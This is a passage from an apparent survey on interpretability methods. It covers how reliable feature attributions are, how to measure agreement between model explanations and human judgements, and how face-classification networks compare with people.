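| Integrated Gradients, starting from zeros | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from a marker for a hidden or unknown word | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The methods in the first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn each word's gradient into a score. A word's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each number in the word's encoding. Scoring words by the overall size of this list almost always found the planted words in BERT, while scoring them by its average, in which positive and negative numbers can cancel, usually missed them. Small details of a method can therefore determine whether its explanations are any good.

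Methods that worked on a simple cue also did not always work on a harder one. For the LSTM, gradient size had a precision of 1.00 for single words in long reviews but about 0.5 for both two-word cues, so it typically found one of the two words.

These results affect how far the word lists described earlier can be trusted. Rönnqvist and colleagues used Integrated Gradients on XLM-R, a model of the same general type as BERT, and it would be worth planting a cue in their classifier before relying on its lists. LIME, which Saynova and colleagues used with a Swedish BERT, did better but still had trouble with some two-word cues. The size of the gradient did best on BERT, but it is never negative, so it can't show whether a word counts for or against a class. A list for "spam" made this way might include "meeting" because the word counts strongly against spam. One would have to delete or insert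 each word to find out which class it favours.

Each result comes from a single trained model, and Bastings and colleagues warn that models of other sizes or types may behave differently. Their advice to prefer the size of the gradient for BERT is therefore little guide to today's much larger language models. The procedure can still be applied to any model that one has the resources to train twice.

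### Cues that nobody suspects

Bastings and colleagues knew which words to look for, but a researcher who compares a model with people usually doesn't, and is often trying to discover that the model uses something odd. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help when the researcher doesn't know what to look for.

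They trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In the training images for one class, they added a cue, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check whether a model had learned the cue, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. If more than 85% of these images then switched to the cue's class, they counted the model as relying on the cue. If fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class, they counted the model as normal.

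They then compared the explanations from the two kinds of model. On images with a visible cue, such as the tag, attributions and TCAV could detect it, but the blur was harder to detect. Attributions also gave false alarms, since they could highlight the tag even for a normal model that did not use it. On images without the cue, which may be all that an unsuspecting user has, none of the methods could reliably distinguish the two kinds of model.

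In a further experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They saw heat maps, TCAV scores, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or only the predictions. Some participants knew that there might be spurious cues. No explanation helped those who didn't know. Among those who did, only TCAV helped, and only for visible cues.

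*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is a more hopeful reply from the same year. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues, and according to its subtitle, some of them may be effective. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Adebayo and colleagues asked both whether the explanations differ and whether people notice, and people may miss a difference that a statistic can detect.

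A class-level explanation has an advantage here because it draws on many inputs, some of which may contain the cue. But if the archive stamp occurs only in the training mail, a list built from this month's mail can't include it. The researcher is more likely to find a hidden cue by explaining the training texts as well as new ones.

### When methods disagree

A researcher who plants a cue knows the right answer in advance, but with an ordinary model may have only several explanations that contradict one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this the disagreement problem, and found that data scientists who ran into it had no established way to resolve it. One simple measure of agreement is the share of top features that two methods have in common. If one method's top five words are "prize", "free", "winner", "claim" and "today", and another's are "prize", "winner", "your", "click"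 and "the", they share two of five, so the agreement is 0.4.

The disagreement can be extreme. Bastings and colleagues show one film review in which the word "eastwood" gets the highest score from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling one from Integrated Gradients. Anyone who wanted to know whether the model had learned to associate the actor's name with good reviews could find support for either answer. Haufe and colleagues warn that a company that has to justify a decision could present whichever explanation suits it.

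Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may be measuring different things. For example, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the credit for $\min(x_1,x_2)$ differently, and both answers follow from their definitions. Methods can also agree and still be wrong, if they share a mistake.

Haufe and colleagues describe a mistake that many methods share. Suppose ordinary messages contain one exclamation mark per hundred words and spam contains three more than that, whatever its length. Length on its own has nothing to do with spam, but a good filter will use it to work out how many exclamation marks to expect. It might calculate

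$$\text{score}=\text{exclamation marks}-\frac{\text{words}}{100}$$

and flag messages that score above 1.5. A spam message of 500 words has eight exclamation marks and scores 8 − 5 = 3. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives +8 to the exclamation marks and −5 to the length. A reader would conclude that the filter considers long messages less likely to be spam. In fact, it gives every spam message a score of 3 and every ordinary message a score of 0, regardless of length.

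Features like length in this example are called suppressor variables, which improve a prediction without being informative on their own. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model needs the patient's age to interpret the reading. Haufe and colleagues report that LIME, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and several other methods all assign importance scores to such variables.

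Deletion doesn't expose the problem. If someone sets the length to zero, an ordinary letter of 500 words with five exclamation marks scores 5, and the filter flags it, so length looks important in this test too. The filter does use length, but it would be a mistake to infer that it treats length as a sign for or against spam. That mistake would make the filter seem to differ from people, who may make the same allowance for long messages without mentioning it. A simple check is to see whether the filter flags long messages more or less often than short ones. Methods of the "pattern" type, which relate the model to one feature at a time, include a similar check and correctly reject the suppressors in Haufe and colleagues' examples.

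### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that some questions about a model can't be answered from attributions at all. Their results apply to methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its output for the baseline.
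- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both. The theorems also assume a moderately rich class of models, in which a model can behave one way near the input and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Under these assumptions, using attributions to infer how the model behaves can be no better than random guessing.

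A filter with only one feature, the number of exclamation marks, is enough to show why. Here are the scores that two such filters give:

| Exclamation marks | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Filter B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

For a message with three exclamation marks and a baseline of none, completeness requires an attribution of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for both filters. But a fourth exclamation mark would raise A's score from 0.7 to 0.9 and lower B's to 0.5. Any rule that predicts this effect from the attribution must give the same answer for both filters, so it can't be right about both.

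The attribution does correctly compare the score for three exclamation marks with the score for none, but that is a different question. Attributions can also mislead when the features are a list of two or more words, even though each word is either present or absent. Suppose a filter gives 0.1 to a message with neither "free" nor "prize", 0.7 to a message with either one, and 0.5 to a message with both, perhaps because genuine shops often use the two together. For a message with both, each word adds 0.6 if it comes first and −0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0.2. Both words therefore appear to be evidence for spam, but deleting either one would raise the spam score to 0.7.

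The theorems show that attributions can fail in this way, but not that they fail for every model. They don't fail for a filter that simply adds up word weights. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggest. Their theorems rely on complicated functions with many piecewise linear parts, but *Sum-of-Parts* proves that attributions also fail for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the example with two words, the pair "free" and "prize" would get a single score of 0.4, exactly what the pair adds to the message.

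Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then querying it directly, many times if necessary. For the filters in the table, that means adding an exclamation mark and checking the score.

### Pictures that can be made to show anything

These theorems don't apply to methods that synthesise an image for a class, because those methods don't give scores. But the images they produce can be manipulated. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) changed networks so that these images, which they call feature visualisations, showed whatever the researchers chose, while the networks processed ordinary photographs much as before.

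The trick exploits the fact that the search for the best image starts from noise or a blank and passes through images that look nothing like photographs. In outline, the altered network calculates

$$F(x)=n(x)\,s(x)+\bigl(1-n(x)\bigr)\,t(x),$$

where $s$ is the original class score, $t$ is a score that is highest for some picture chosen in advance, and $n$ is close to 1 for photographs and close to 0 for anything else. On photographs, the network gives the original score. The search begins where $n$ is close to 0, so it climbs towards the chosen picture.

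The demonstration also shows that a network's response to synthetic images can be unrelated to its response to photographs. Few people who compare a classifier with human judgements need to worry about sabotage, but the two responses can differ without any tampering. Similar tampering would work against LIME, because a model can easily distinguish a message with a third of its words missing from a normal one.

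### Which errors disappear in an average

A class-level explanation combines hundreds or thousands of local ones, and it is tempting to think that their errors cancel out. Some do. Suppose a method's score for a word in text $i$ is the true contribution $t_i$, plus an error $b$ that is the same in every text, plus a random error $e_i$. The average over $n$ texts is then

$$\bar a=\bar t+b+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i.$$

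If the random errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.30, the average of $n$ errors has a standard deviation of $0.30/\sqrt n$. This is 0.06 for a word that occurs in 25 texts and 0.01 for one that occurs in 900. Averaging does not reduce $b$, so if $b$ is 0.10, it is still 0.10 after a million texts.

| Source of error | Does it shrink with more texts? | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
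| LIME's random choice of altered copies | Yes | Run LIME again on the same texts |
| Random replacements in the anchor algorithm | Yes | Run it again with other replacements |
| An unsuitable baseline for Integrated Gradients | No | Try another baseline |
| The model's reaction to broken texts | No | Insert words into intact texts |
| Scores for suppressor variables | No | Check whether the labels vary with the feature |
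| Positive scores for words whose deletion raises the class score | No | Delete the words one at a time |

Mor and colleagues' experiments fit the first half of this account. When they let the anchor algorithm accept words on weaker evidence, the combined lists generally scored at least as well on AOPC, with a slight loss in one case. Bastings and colleagues' results for BERT indicate how large the problem in the second half can be. For a single planted word in short reviews, changing the baseline of Integrated Gradients from zeros to the hidden-word marker raised its precision from 0.29 to 0.71. Explaining more reviews with the zero baseline would only have estimated the wrong scores more exactly.

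Averaging doesn't even remove random errors if one takes absolute values first, as the SHAP package does for its rankings, because positive and negative errors then can't cancel. If "the" contributes nothing and its scores follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10, its average absolute score will be about 0.08, however many texts are averaged. A word that contributes 0.05 every time, with little noise in its scores, would rank below it.

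A common way to check a list is to split the texts into two random halves and build a list from each. If the lists agree, random error is small, but both may still contain the same systematic error.

*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that one can't assume errors to be independent, either. The researchers trained nine copies of a model for each of three tasks: recognising a speaker's gender, who was speaking, and what a spoken command asked for. All the copies were at least 99% accurate on average. The researchers then compared, between copies, the 20% of each recording that an attribution method scored highest. The overlap was below 60% for most combinations of task and method, and for LIME it was often barely above the roughly 20% expected by chance.

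Averaging the scores over each word did not help, although it should have if the errors in neighbouring slices of sound were independent. Shen and colleagues suggest that each slice has a tiny, noisy effect, and that the slices are highly correlated and redundant. Or the copies may rely on different parts of a recording, in which case some of the disagreement would not be error. Agreement was much higher for spoken commands when the researchers silenced whole words and measured the effect. It stayed low for gender and speaker, presumably because a voice is recognisable throughout a recording.

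The study combines scores within one recording rather than over a class, and it tests whether scores are consistent, not whether they are true. It still gives a good reason to choose the units before making the explanation. For example, deleting the phrase "free prize" and measuring the effect is a better way to find out how much a classifier relies on it than adding up the scores of its two words.

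Even an exact average may describe few of the texts behind it. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure both how often a general statement about scores holds and how precise it is, which they call sharpness. Their rule based on "memorable" had a sharpness of 99.8% but was almost always false. Widening its range made it mostly true but reduced its sharpness to 28.6%. These measures only compare a summary with the attributions, so they can't show that the attributions are right.

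A second method helps only if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give scores to suppressors, so agreement among the three wouldn't rule out that error. Inserting words into intact texts and planting a cue are better second checks, because neither uses attributions to determine the right answer. A comparison with people usually depends on a few features, such as five words that are in the model's list but not in the human account. A researcher can add each of these words, however they were found, to a few hundred ordinary messages and count how many labels change.

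## Measuring how far the explanation matches the human account

After checking that an explanation is true of the model, a researcher can measure how well it matches the human account. If both are word lists, the researcher can count the words they share. Two lists drawn from the same vocabulary will share some words by chance, so the count means little unless it is compared with the number expected by chance.

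### Word lists and their chance level

Two random lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ words from the same $N$ candidates share $n_1n_2/N$ words on average. If a classifier's list and a human list each contain 20 of 200 candidate words, they would share an average of 20 × 20/200 = 2 by chance. The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists. If the two lists share 8 words, the overlap is 8/(20 + 20 − 8) = 0.25. Two random lists would share eight or more words only about once in 7,000 attempts, so this overlap is well above chance even though 0.25 looks low.

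Now suppose that removing the stop words before making the lists leaves 60 candidates. The lists still have 20 words each and share 8. The last column of the table gives the fraction of the possible improvement over chance that the lists achieve, (shared − chance)/(20 − chance).

| Candidates | Shared by chance | Probability of sharing 8 or more | Jaccard overlap | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
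| 200 | 2 | 0.01% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 6.7 | 31% | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The same eight words are strong evidence of agreement in the first case and almost none in the second.

Removing stop words can produce the agreement. Suppose people's 20 words all come from the 60 content words. The classifier's top 20 consists of 14 stop words and 6 content words, and its ranking of content words is unrelated to people's choices. The two lists will share 6 × 20/60 = 2 words on average. If the researcher deletes the stop words and moves the next 14 content words up, the lists will share 6.7 words on average, and the Jaccard overlap will rise from about 0.05 to 0.20, even though the classifier still relies mainly on words like "the".

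Researchers usually remove stop words to make a list readable, and may then credit the classifier with agreement that the filtering produced. Saynova and colleagues' sorted lists for the Swedish parties have this weakness. It is safer to report the overlap before and after filtering, with a chance level for each, and the share of the classifier's total attribution that went to the deleted words.

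The formula for chance assumes that every word is equally likely to make a list. But common words are more likely to make both lists, so the true chance level is higher. One way to estimate it is to draw many random lists with the same mix of common and rare words as the classifier's list. Another useful comparison is a TF-IDF list, which involves no classifier. If it shares as many words with the human list as the classifier's list does, the classifier's match with the human list may show only that both describe the texts.

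Exact matching also counts "prize" and "reward" as a disagreement. Researchers can group synonyms to avoid this, but should do so before seeing either list. Grouping reduces the number of candidates, so they need to recalculate the agreement expected by chance.

### Comparing regions of an image

For photographs, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, compare the pixels that people marked, $G$, with the pixels that an attribution method gives the highest scores, $S$. They calculate three numbers:

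$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|G\cup S|},\qquad \mathrm{GTC}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|G|},\qquad \mathrm{SC}=\frac{|G\cap S|}{|S|}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the Jaccard overlap applied to pixels. Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the share of the human region that the model uses. Saliency coverage (SC) is the share of the model's region that lies inside the human region.

Suppose a photograph of a dog is divided into 100 squares, and people mark the 40 that show the dog. Network X relies on 20 squares, 15 of them on the dog. Network Y relies on 80 squares, 38 of them on the dog.

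| Network | IoU | GTC | SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Y | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

Network Y has the higher IoU even though more than half of the squares it uses are background, so SC is the better measure for finding spurious cues. Its chance level is also easy to calculate. The dog fills 40% of the photograph, so squares chosen at random would have an average SC of 0.40, and Y's 0.48 is hardly better. However, photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so a model region that was always in the centre would beat this chance level even if the model had learned nothing about dogs. A chance level calculated by comparing each model region with the human region from a different photograph would correct for this.

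Boggust and colleagues combine the scores with whether the label was right, which gives eight patterns.

| Scores | Label correct | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned: nearly the whole trailer truck | Confuser: a moped labelled "motor scooter" |
| High SC, low GTC | Sufficient subset: only the tractor's tyre | Insufficient subset: two dogs' faces, when the label is "shopping cart" |
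| High GTC, low SC | Context dependent: the streetcar and its tracks | Context confusion: a truck and the field beside it, labelled "harvester" |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context: a helmet, for "snowmobile" | Distractor: a church behind a moped, labelled "church" |

Sorting predictions this way makes it quick to find the images worth examining. When a dermatologist used the method on a melanoma classifier with a balanced accuracy of 82%, the "sufficient context" group included images in which the classifier relied on artefacts that appeared only in pictures of benign lesions. After seeing how many there were, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." But some reliance on the skin around a lesion seemed interesting, because cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge. A low SC can therefore also result from a real cue that people miss.

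The patterns have no fixed boundaries, because a score counts as high or low relative to the other scores. Those scores depend on the attribution method and on the threshold for including a pixel. A stricter threshold usually raises SC and lowers GTC. Boggust and colleagues therefore advise comparing scores only within one method and one threshold.

The human region may also be a poor record of what people use. On ImageNet it is a box around the object, but people may need only the face to recognise a dog, or may need the ice rink to recognise a puck. In the beer reviews that Boggust and colleagues also analysed, annotators marked whole sentences, including stop words. If a marked sentence has 12 words and the model relies on only the four informative ones, SC is 1 but IoU is only 0.33. Measured agreement can be too low when the human account includes stop words, or too high when they are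 deleted from the model's list.

Judging the match by eye has a different bias. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) showed 90 people nine versions of each saliency map for an image classifier, differing in the range of scores displayed. Participants selected the versions they thought captured the object. On average they accepted 3.6 of the nine when the map extended well beyond the object, but 2.4 when it covered only part of it. Such judges would probably prefer network Y to network X, the opposite of the preference needed to find spurious cues. They also accepted more versions of the overextended maps when these were drawn as heat maps (3.9) or contour lines (4.2) than as plain masks (2.6), so the drawing style affected how they judged the same explanation.

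### From single images to a class

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, turn these scores into a single figure by averaging them over a dataset:

$$\mathrm{EA}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the score for image $i$. They use IoU and the Pointing Game, which gives 1 if the model's single most important pixel lies in the human region and 0 if it doesn't.

For a class-level comparison, the average should cover only the images that the model assigns to the class. An average over the whole dataset can hide a class with a low score. If 19 classes have an average IoU of 0.50 and one has 0.10, perhaps because the model relies on a photographer's tag, the overall average is still 0.48. A class average can also hide a mixture of two cues, but reporting how many images of the class fall into each of the eight patterns would reveal it.

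Bang and colleagues tested the averages on classifiers with known faults. They trained one on images of handwritten digits, each with an added square whose colour was matched to the digit. They trained another to recognise smiles in photographs where people with black hair were usually smiling and people with blond hair were not. For comparison, they trained two more classifiers on data without these links. The last column of the table gives the Pointing Game score, with the digit or the mouth as the human region.

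| Classifier | Accuracy when the cue helps (%) | Accuracy when it doesn't (%) | Most important pixel in the human region (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, random colours | 98.1 | 98.1 | 69.9 |
| Digits, matching colours | 99.6 | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Smiles, balanced hair colour | 91.8 | 92.4 | 26.3 |
| Smiles, biased hair colour | 93.6 | 66.2 | 0.0 |

In both tasks, the faulty classifier was more accurate on test images that contained the cue, so ordinary testing would have favoured it. The Pointing Game exposed both faults without anyone having to guess the cue.

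The result still depends on choosing a suitable human region. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of the smile classifier on the balanced data, and all three were 92–93% accurate. The most important pixel was in the mouth in 84% of images for one copy, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, which relied more on the nose. When the human region was the skin instead of the mouth, the pixel fell inside it in over 99% of images for all three. Skin covers most of a face, so that figure would be high for almost any classifier that used the face.

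Among 195 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, higher accuracy did not always come with a higher score. For example, three networks with accuracies of 81–82% had average IoUs of 0.35, 0.47 and 0.57. With a different attribution method, the most important pixel was inside the box in 45% of images for a network with 85% accuracy, compared with 78% for a small network with 63% accuracy. The scores also did not predict how well a network adapted to a new set of images.

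Comparing explanations therefore adds information that accuracy doesn't provide, but the scores also depend on the dataset and the attribution method. Bang and colleagues think the small network scored well partly because ImageNet's boxes are large, so a scattered heat map can easily land inside them. The attribution method mattered even more. The networks' average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks on plain gradients, but their maps also had a different, blocky structure, so the two types can't be fairly compared this way. The choice between IoU and the Pointing Game mattered less, since both ranked the networks similarly (a rank correlation of 0.90).

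### Comparing confusions with a human taxonomy

Another approach is to check which classes a model confuses. People group oaks with maples and buses with trucks, and a model that has learned the same groups should confuse oaks with maples more often than with buses. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) tests this with a human taxonomy, such as one that places "oak" and "maple" under "tree". The method adds the probability that the model gives each class to every group above that class.

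Suppose the taxonomy has three groups: trees (oak, maple, pine), large animals (elephant, camel) and vegetables (mushroom, pepper). A classifier is given three photographs. For each one, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to its top class and 0.2 to each of two others.

| Photograph | Class probabilities | Group probabilities | Entropy over classes | Entropy over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | oak 0.6, maple 0.2, pine 0.2 | trees 1.0 | 1.37 | 0 |
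| 2 | elephant 0.6, mushroom 0.2, oak 0.2 | animals 0.6, vegetables 0.2, trees 0.2 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 3 | oak 0.6, maple 0.2, mushroom 0.2 | trees 0.8, vegetables 0.2 | 1.37 | 0.72 |

Entropy, $H(V)=-\sum_{v\in V}v\log_2 v$, is zero when the model is certain. The classifier is equally uncertain about the class in all three photographs, but it is certain that photograph 1 shows a tree, while in photograph 2 it confuses things that people distinguish.

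Boggust and colleagues define three measures:

- Abstraction match is the average fall in entropy from one level of the taxonomy to the level above. The falls here are 1.37, 0 and 0.65, so the average is 0.67.
- Subgraph preference is the share of inputs for which the highest probability in one part of the taxonomy exceeds the highest in another part. A tree species beats every animal in photographs 1 and 3, so the preference for trees over animals is 2/3.
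- Concept co-confusion shows how often and how evenly the model divides its probability between two concepts. It adds up the entropy of the pair over all inputs and divides by the maximum. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 contribute 0.97, while 0.9 and 0.1 contribute 0.47.

Written as formulas, abstraction match and co-confusion are

$$M=\frac1{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\bigl[H(V_i^{\text{lower}})-H(V_i^{\text{upper}})\bigr],\qquad C(k,l)=\frac{\sum_{i\in D} H([v_{ik},v_{il}])}{\sum_{i\in D} H([0.5,0.5])},$$

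where $D$ is the set of inputs, $V_i$ the probabilities at one level for input $i$, and $v_{ik}$ the probability of concept $k$.

The printed formula for co-confusion doesn't rescale the two classes' probabilities to add up to 1, so a pair can add to the score even when the classifier gave one of the classes no probability. For photograph 1, "oak" at 0.6 and "mushroom" at 0 contribute 0.44. Rescaling would fix this, but it would also count probabilities of 0.01 and 0.01 as complete confusion. A high score is best interpreted after looking at the photographs behind it.

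The first case study used CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, which its makers sorted into 20 groups of five. The classifier was 67.7% accurate. It was confident in one class, or at least one group, for nearly half of the test images, and these accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. Half of its mistakes occurred on images where its prediction was spread across at least four unrelated concepts. By contrast, its uncertainty about images of people was mostly between classes in the same group. Moving up from "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman" to "people" removed 74% of that uncertainty.

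Some of the mismatches probably reflect the taxonomy more than the classifier. CIFAR-100 groups sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals, so a classifier that gives shark and dolphin similar probabilities seems to cross a major boundary. People might well be unsure too if they saw the same photograph at 32 by 32 pixels. Each group also had to contain exactly five classes, which produced two arbitrary groups of vehicles. A taxonomy, like a list of typical features, records what people know about things, which may differ from how they recognise them.

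The second case study applied the method to five older language models, which had to fill in a missing word such as a person's occupation. The taxonomy came from WordNet, a dictionary that links specific words to general ones. In an earlier test that compared one specific correct answer with one general one, BERT-large preferred the specific answer for 72% of occupations and 42% of locations. When Boggust and colleagues compared all the more specific answers with all the more general ones, the figures rose to 82% and 97%. They consider the wider test more accurate, but it compares the highest probability in each set, and the larger set is more likely to contain the highest by chance.

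The same problem affects the finding that models often prefer a wrong answer to any correct one. BERT-large gave its highest probability to a correct occupation, at any level of generality, in only 1.2% of cases. But if a prompt had 10 correct answers and 990 wrong ones, a model choosing at random would pick a correct one 1% of the time, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers of each kind there were. Co-confusion seems more informative here. One of the three language-model specialists who tried the method was surprised by how often a model confused "lawyer" with "painter".

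In the third case study, Boggust and colleagues used human labels in place of a model's probabilities. The labels came from MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records that medical coders have labelled with diseases and procedures from an international classification, the ICD-9. Four coding experts looked at 3,372 records and worried about how often the coders had used vague labels such as "other and unspecified anemias", when good practice is to ask the doctor for details. A model trained on these records could learn the same habit, so a mismatch with the official taxonomy may come from the labels.

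The method uses only output probabilities, so it has none of the faults of attribution methods, such as dependence on a baseline, a threshold or broken texts. However, it can't show which evidence the model used. Boggust and colleagues suggest that a classifier might confuse elephants with mushrooms because both are grey, but the probabilities can't confirm this. They also acknowledge that the method can't assess a model that is confidently right. The horse classifier that relied on a photographer's tag might have given the tagged photographs a very high probability of "horse", leaving no confusion to analyse.

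### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on the form of the human account and on which kind of mismatch matters most.

| Human account | What one wants to know | Measure | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Whether the model uses the same words | Shared words, corrected for chance | Random lists from the same filtered vocabulary |
| Marked regions | Whether the model uses anything else | SC | Share of the image that people marked |
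| Marked regions | Whether the model uses everything people marked | GTC | Share of the image that the model uses |
| Marked regions | Whether the model's main cue is a human one | Pointing Game | Share of the image that people marked |
| Taxonomy | Whether the model confuses what people group together | Abstraction match | The same taxonomy with the classes shuffled |

SC and GTC also work for word lists. If 15 of a classifier's 20 words are on a human list of 60, SC is 0.75, the share of the classifier's words that are on the human list, and GTC is 0.25, the share of the human list that the classifier's words cover. The Jaccard overlap combines these into a single figure, 0.23. When people have scored every feature, a rank correlation uses more of the information than these overlap measures do. Researchers have to choose the measure before they see the results.

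Shuffling the taxonomy is necessary because any grouping reduces entropy. If an untrained network gave each of the 100 CIFAR classes a probability of 1%, grouping them into 20 sets of five would still reduce the entropy from 6.64 to 4.32, or by 35%. This is a larger absolute fall than is possible for photograph 1. Repeating the calculation with the classes assigned to groups at random shows how much of the fall comes from grouping alone.

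### Using a ceiling and a baseline

With a noise ceiling and a baseline model, a researcher can place a score on a scale between the two:

$$\text{relative score}=\frac{\text{model}-\text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{baseline}}.$$

If two groups of people agree at 0.60, an untrained model scores 0.10 against them and the trained model scores 0.40, the trained model's relative score is (0.40 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10) = 0.60. All three figures must come from the same procedure, with the same list length, filter and threshold. Removing stop words, for example, may raise both the agreement among people and the model's agreement with them, so comparing the filtered model with human agreement measured without the filter would overstate its relative score.

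To get a baseline, the researcher applies the same explanation method to an untrained model, which has the same design as the model under test but random weights. Its score shows how much agreement comes from the explanation method and the data. Guided Backpropagation, which failed the scrambled-weights test, would probably give even an untrained network a good overlap with the regions people drew around objects. If the baseline is close to the ceiling, the measure can't distinguish good models from bad ones, and the researcher needs a different one.

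A deliberately flawed model shows what a bad score looks like. In Bang and colleagues' digit experiment, the flawed classifier scored 4.8% on the Pointing Game and the sound one 69.9%, so a new classifier at 37% would be about halfway between them. For smiles, the sound classifier, which was known not to depend on hair colour, scored only 26.3%. A new classifier at 25% would be almost level with it, though far below a perfect score of 100%.

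Both these cues lay outside the human region, where SC and the Pointing Game can detect them, but the planted flaw has to resemble the one the researcher fears. Bang and colleagues point out that a classifier might look at the apple and still use only its colour, because every apple in the training data was red. A researcher worried about this could train a network only on photographs of red apples and measure its overlap with the human regions. If it scores as well as a network trained on apples of all colours, a high overlap can't rule out that the classifier under test recognises apples by their redness.

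## What comparisons between models and people have found

The largest comparisons of models with people score one photograph or sentence at a time and average the results over thousands of them. Two studies of faces come closer to a class-level comparison, because each produced a template of what people and a network associate with a whole class.

### Templates of male and female faces

The main network in Song and colleagues' reverse-correlation study of male and female faces was VGG-Face, first trained to recognise 2,662 individuals. After further training, it correctly labelled 98.6% of test photographs as male or female. The class-level templates from the network and from the 16 human participants correlated at 0.73.

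The noise consisted of 4,092 wave patterns at five scales, from 2 to 32 cycles across the image, so the researchers could compare the templates at each scale. They also tested AlexNet, an older network that had first learned to sort objects into 1,000 categories.

| Cycles across the image | Number of wave patterns | Correlation of VGG-Face with people | Correlation of AlexNet with people |
|---|---|---|---|
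| 2 | 12 | 0.87 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 192 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 768 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 3,072 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| All | 4,092 | 0.73 | −0.04 |

VGG-Face and people clearly share the broad pattern of light and dark that separates male from female faces. It is harder to say whether they differ on fine detail, because the human template comes from 16,000 trials, which is not many for estimating the effects of 3,072 fine patterns. Only 12 patterns of any scale significantly affected people's answers, compared with 104 for VGG-Face. Splitting the human trials in half and correlating the two resulting templates at each scale would show how high the figures in the lower rows could have been.

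In the same study, the 1,885 patterns that made up 80% of the total effect on VGG-Face made up 48% of the total effect on people. A random selection of the same size would have made up about 46%, because 1,885 is 46% of all the patterns.

AlexNet labelled 89.3% of the test photographs correctly, but its template had nothing in common with people's. The template of VGG-16, which has the same design as VGG-Face but was trained to classify objects, also had little in common with people's. Song and colleagues conclude that AlexNet used completely different information from people, and that a network must learn to tell individuals apart before it classifies faces as people do.

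The first conclusion is too strong, because AlexNet's template may not accurately describe how AlexNet classifies faces. The researchers matched each template against 26,902 real faces and measured how well the resulting scores separated men from women. The VGG-Face template separated them by 1.62 standard deviations and the human template by 1.58. A scrambled template separated them by 0.30, and AlexNet's by 0.35 in the wrong direction. A network that classifies 89.3% of photographs correctly must be using information that this template doesn't capture. AlexNet had also leaned towards "male" on the noisy faces, possibly because they were too unlike the photographs it was trained on. The correlation of −0.04 shows that the templates differ, but it is weak evidence about which features AlexNet uses on real faces.

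### Faces that resemble a colleague

Daube and colleagues asked whether networks that predict people's judgements do so from the same features. They trained five networks of the same basic design on about three million generated faces, each with a different task:

- place images of the same person close together;
- name the person;
- name the person and six other properties of the image;
- reconstruct the image;
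- reconstruct a frontal view of the person from any angle.

For each of the 14 participants, a separate linear model was fitted to predict likeness ratings from a network's activations. The network that reconstructed frontal views gave the best predictions, with the other reconstruction network close behind. Both did about as well as a model given the true three-dimensional shape of every face. The better a network predicted the ratings, the more its predictions overlapped with those from shape. The settings for skin texture didn't predict the ratings, so shape seems to have been the evidence that the participants and the networks both used.

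A much simpler model called this result into question by predicting the ratings almost as well as the best networks. It compressed the pixels of each image into 512 numbers without learning anything about faces. To tell the models apart, the researchers altered the colleagues' faces by turning them 30° to either side, ageing them to 80 or changing their sex, and asked 12 new people to identify them. The pixel model matched people poorly on the turned faces, although it did slightly better than the best network on the aged ones. Its success on the original ratings had depended on every face being shown from the same angle.

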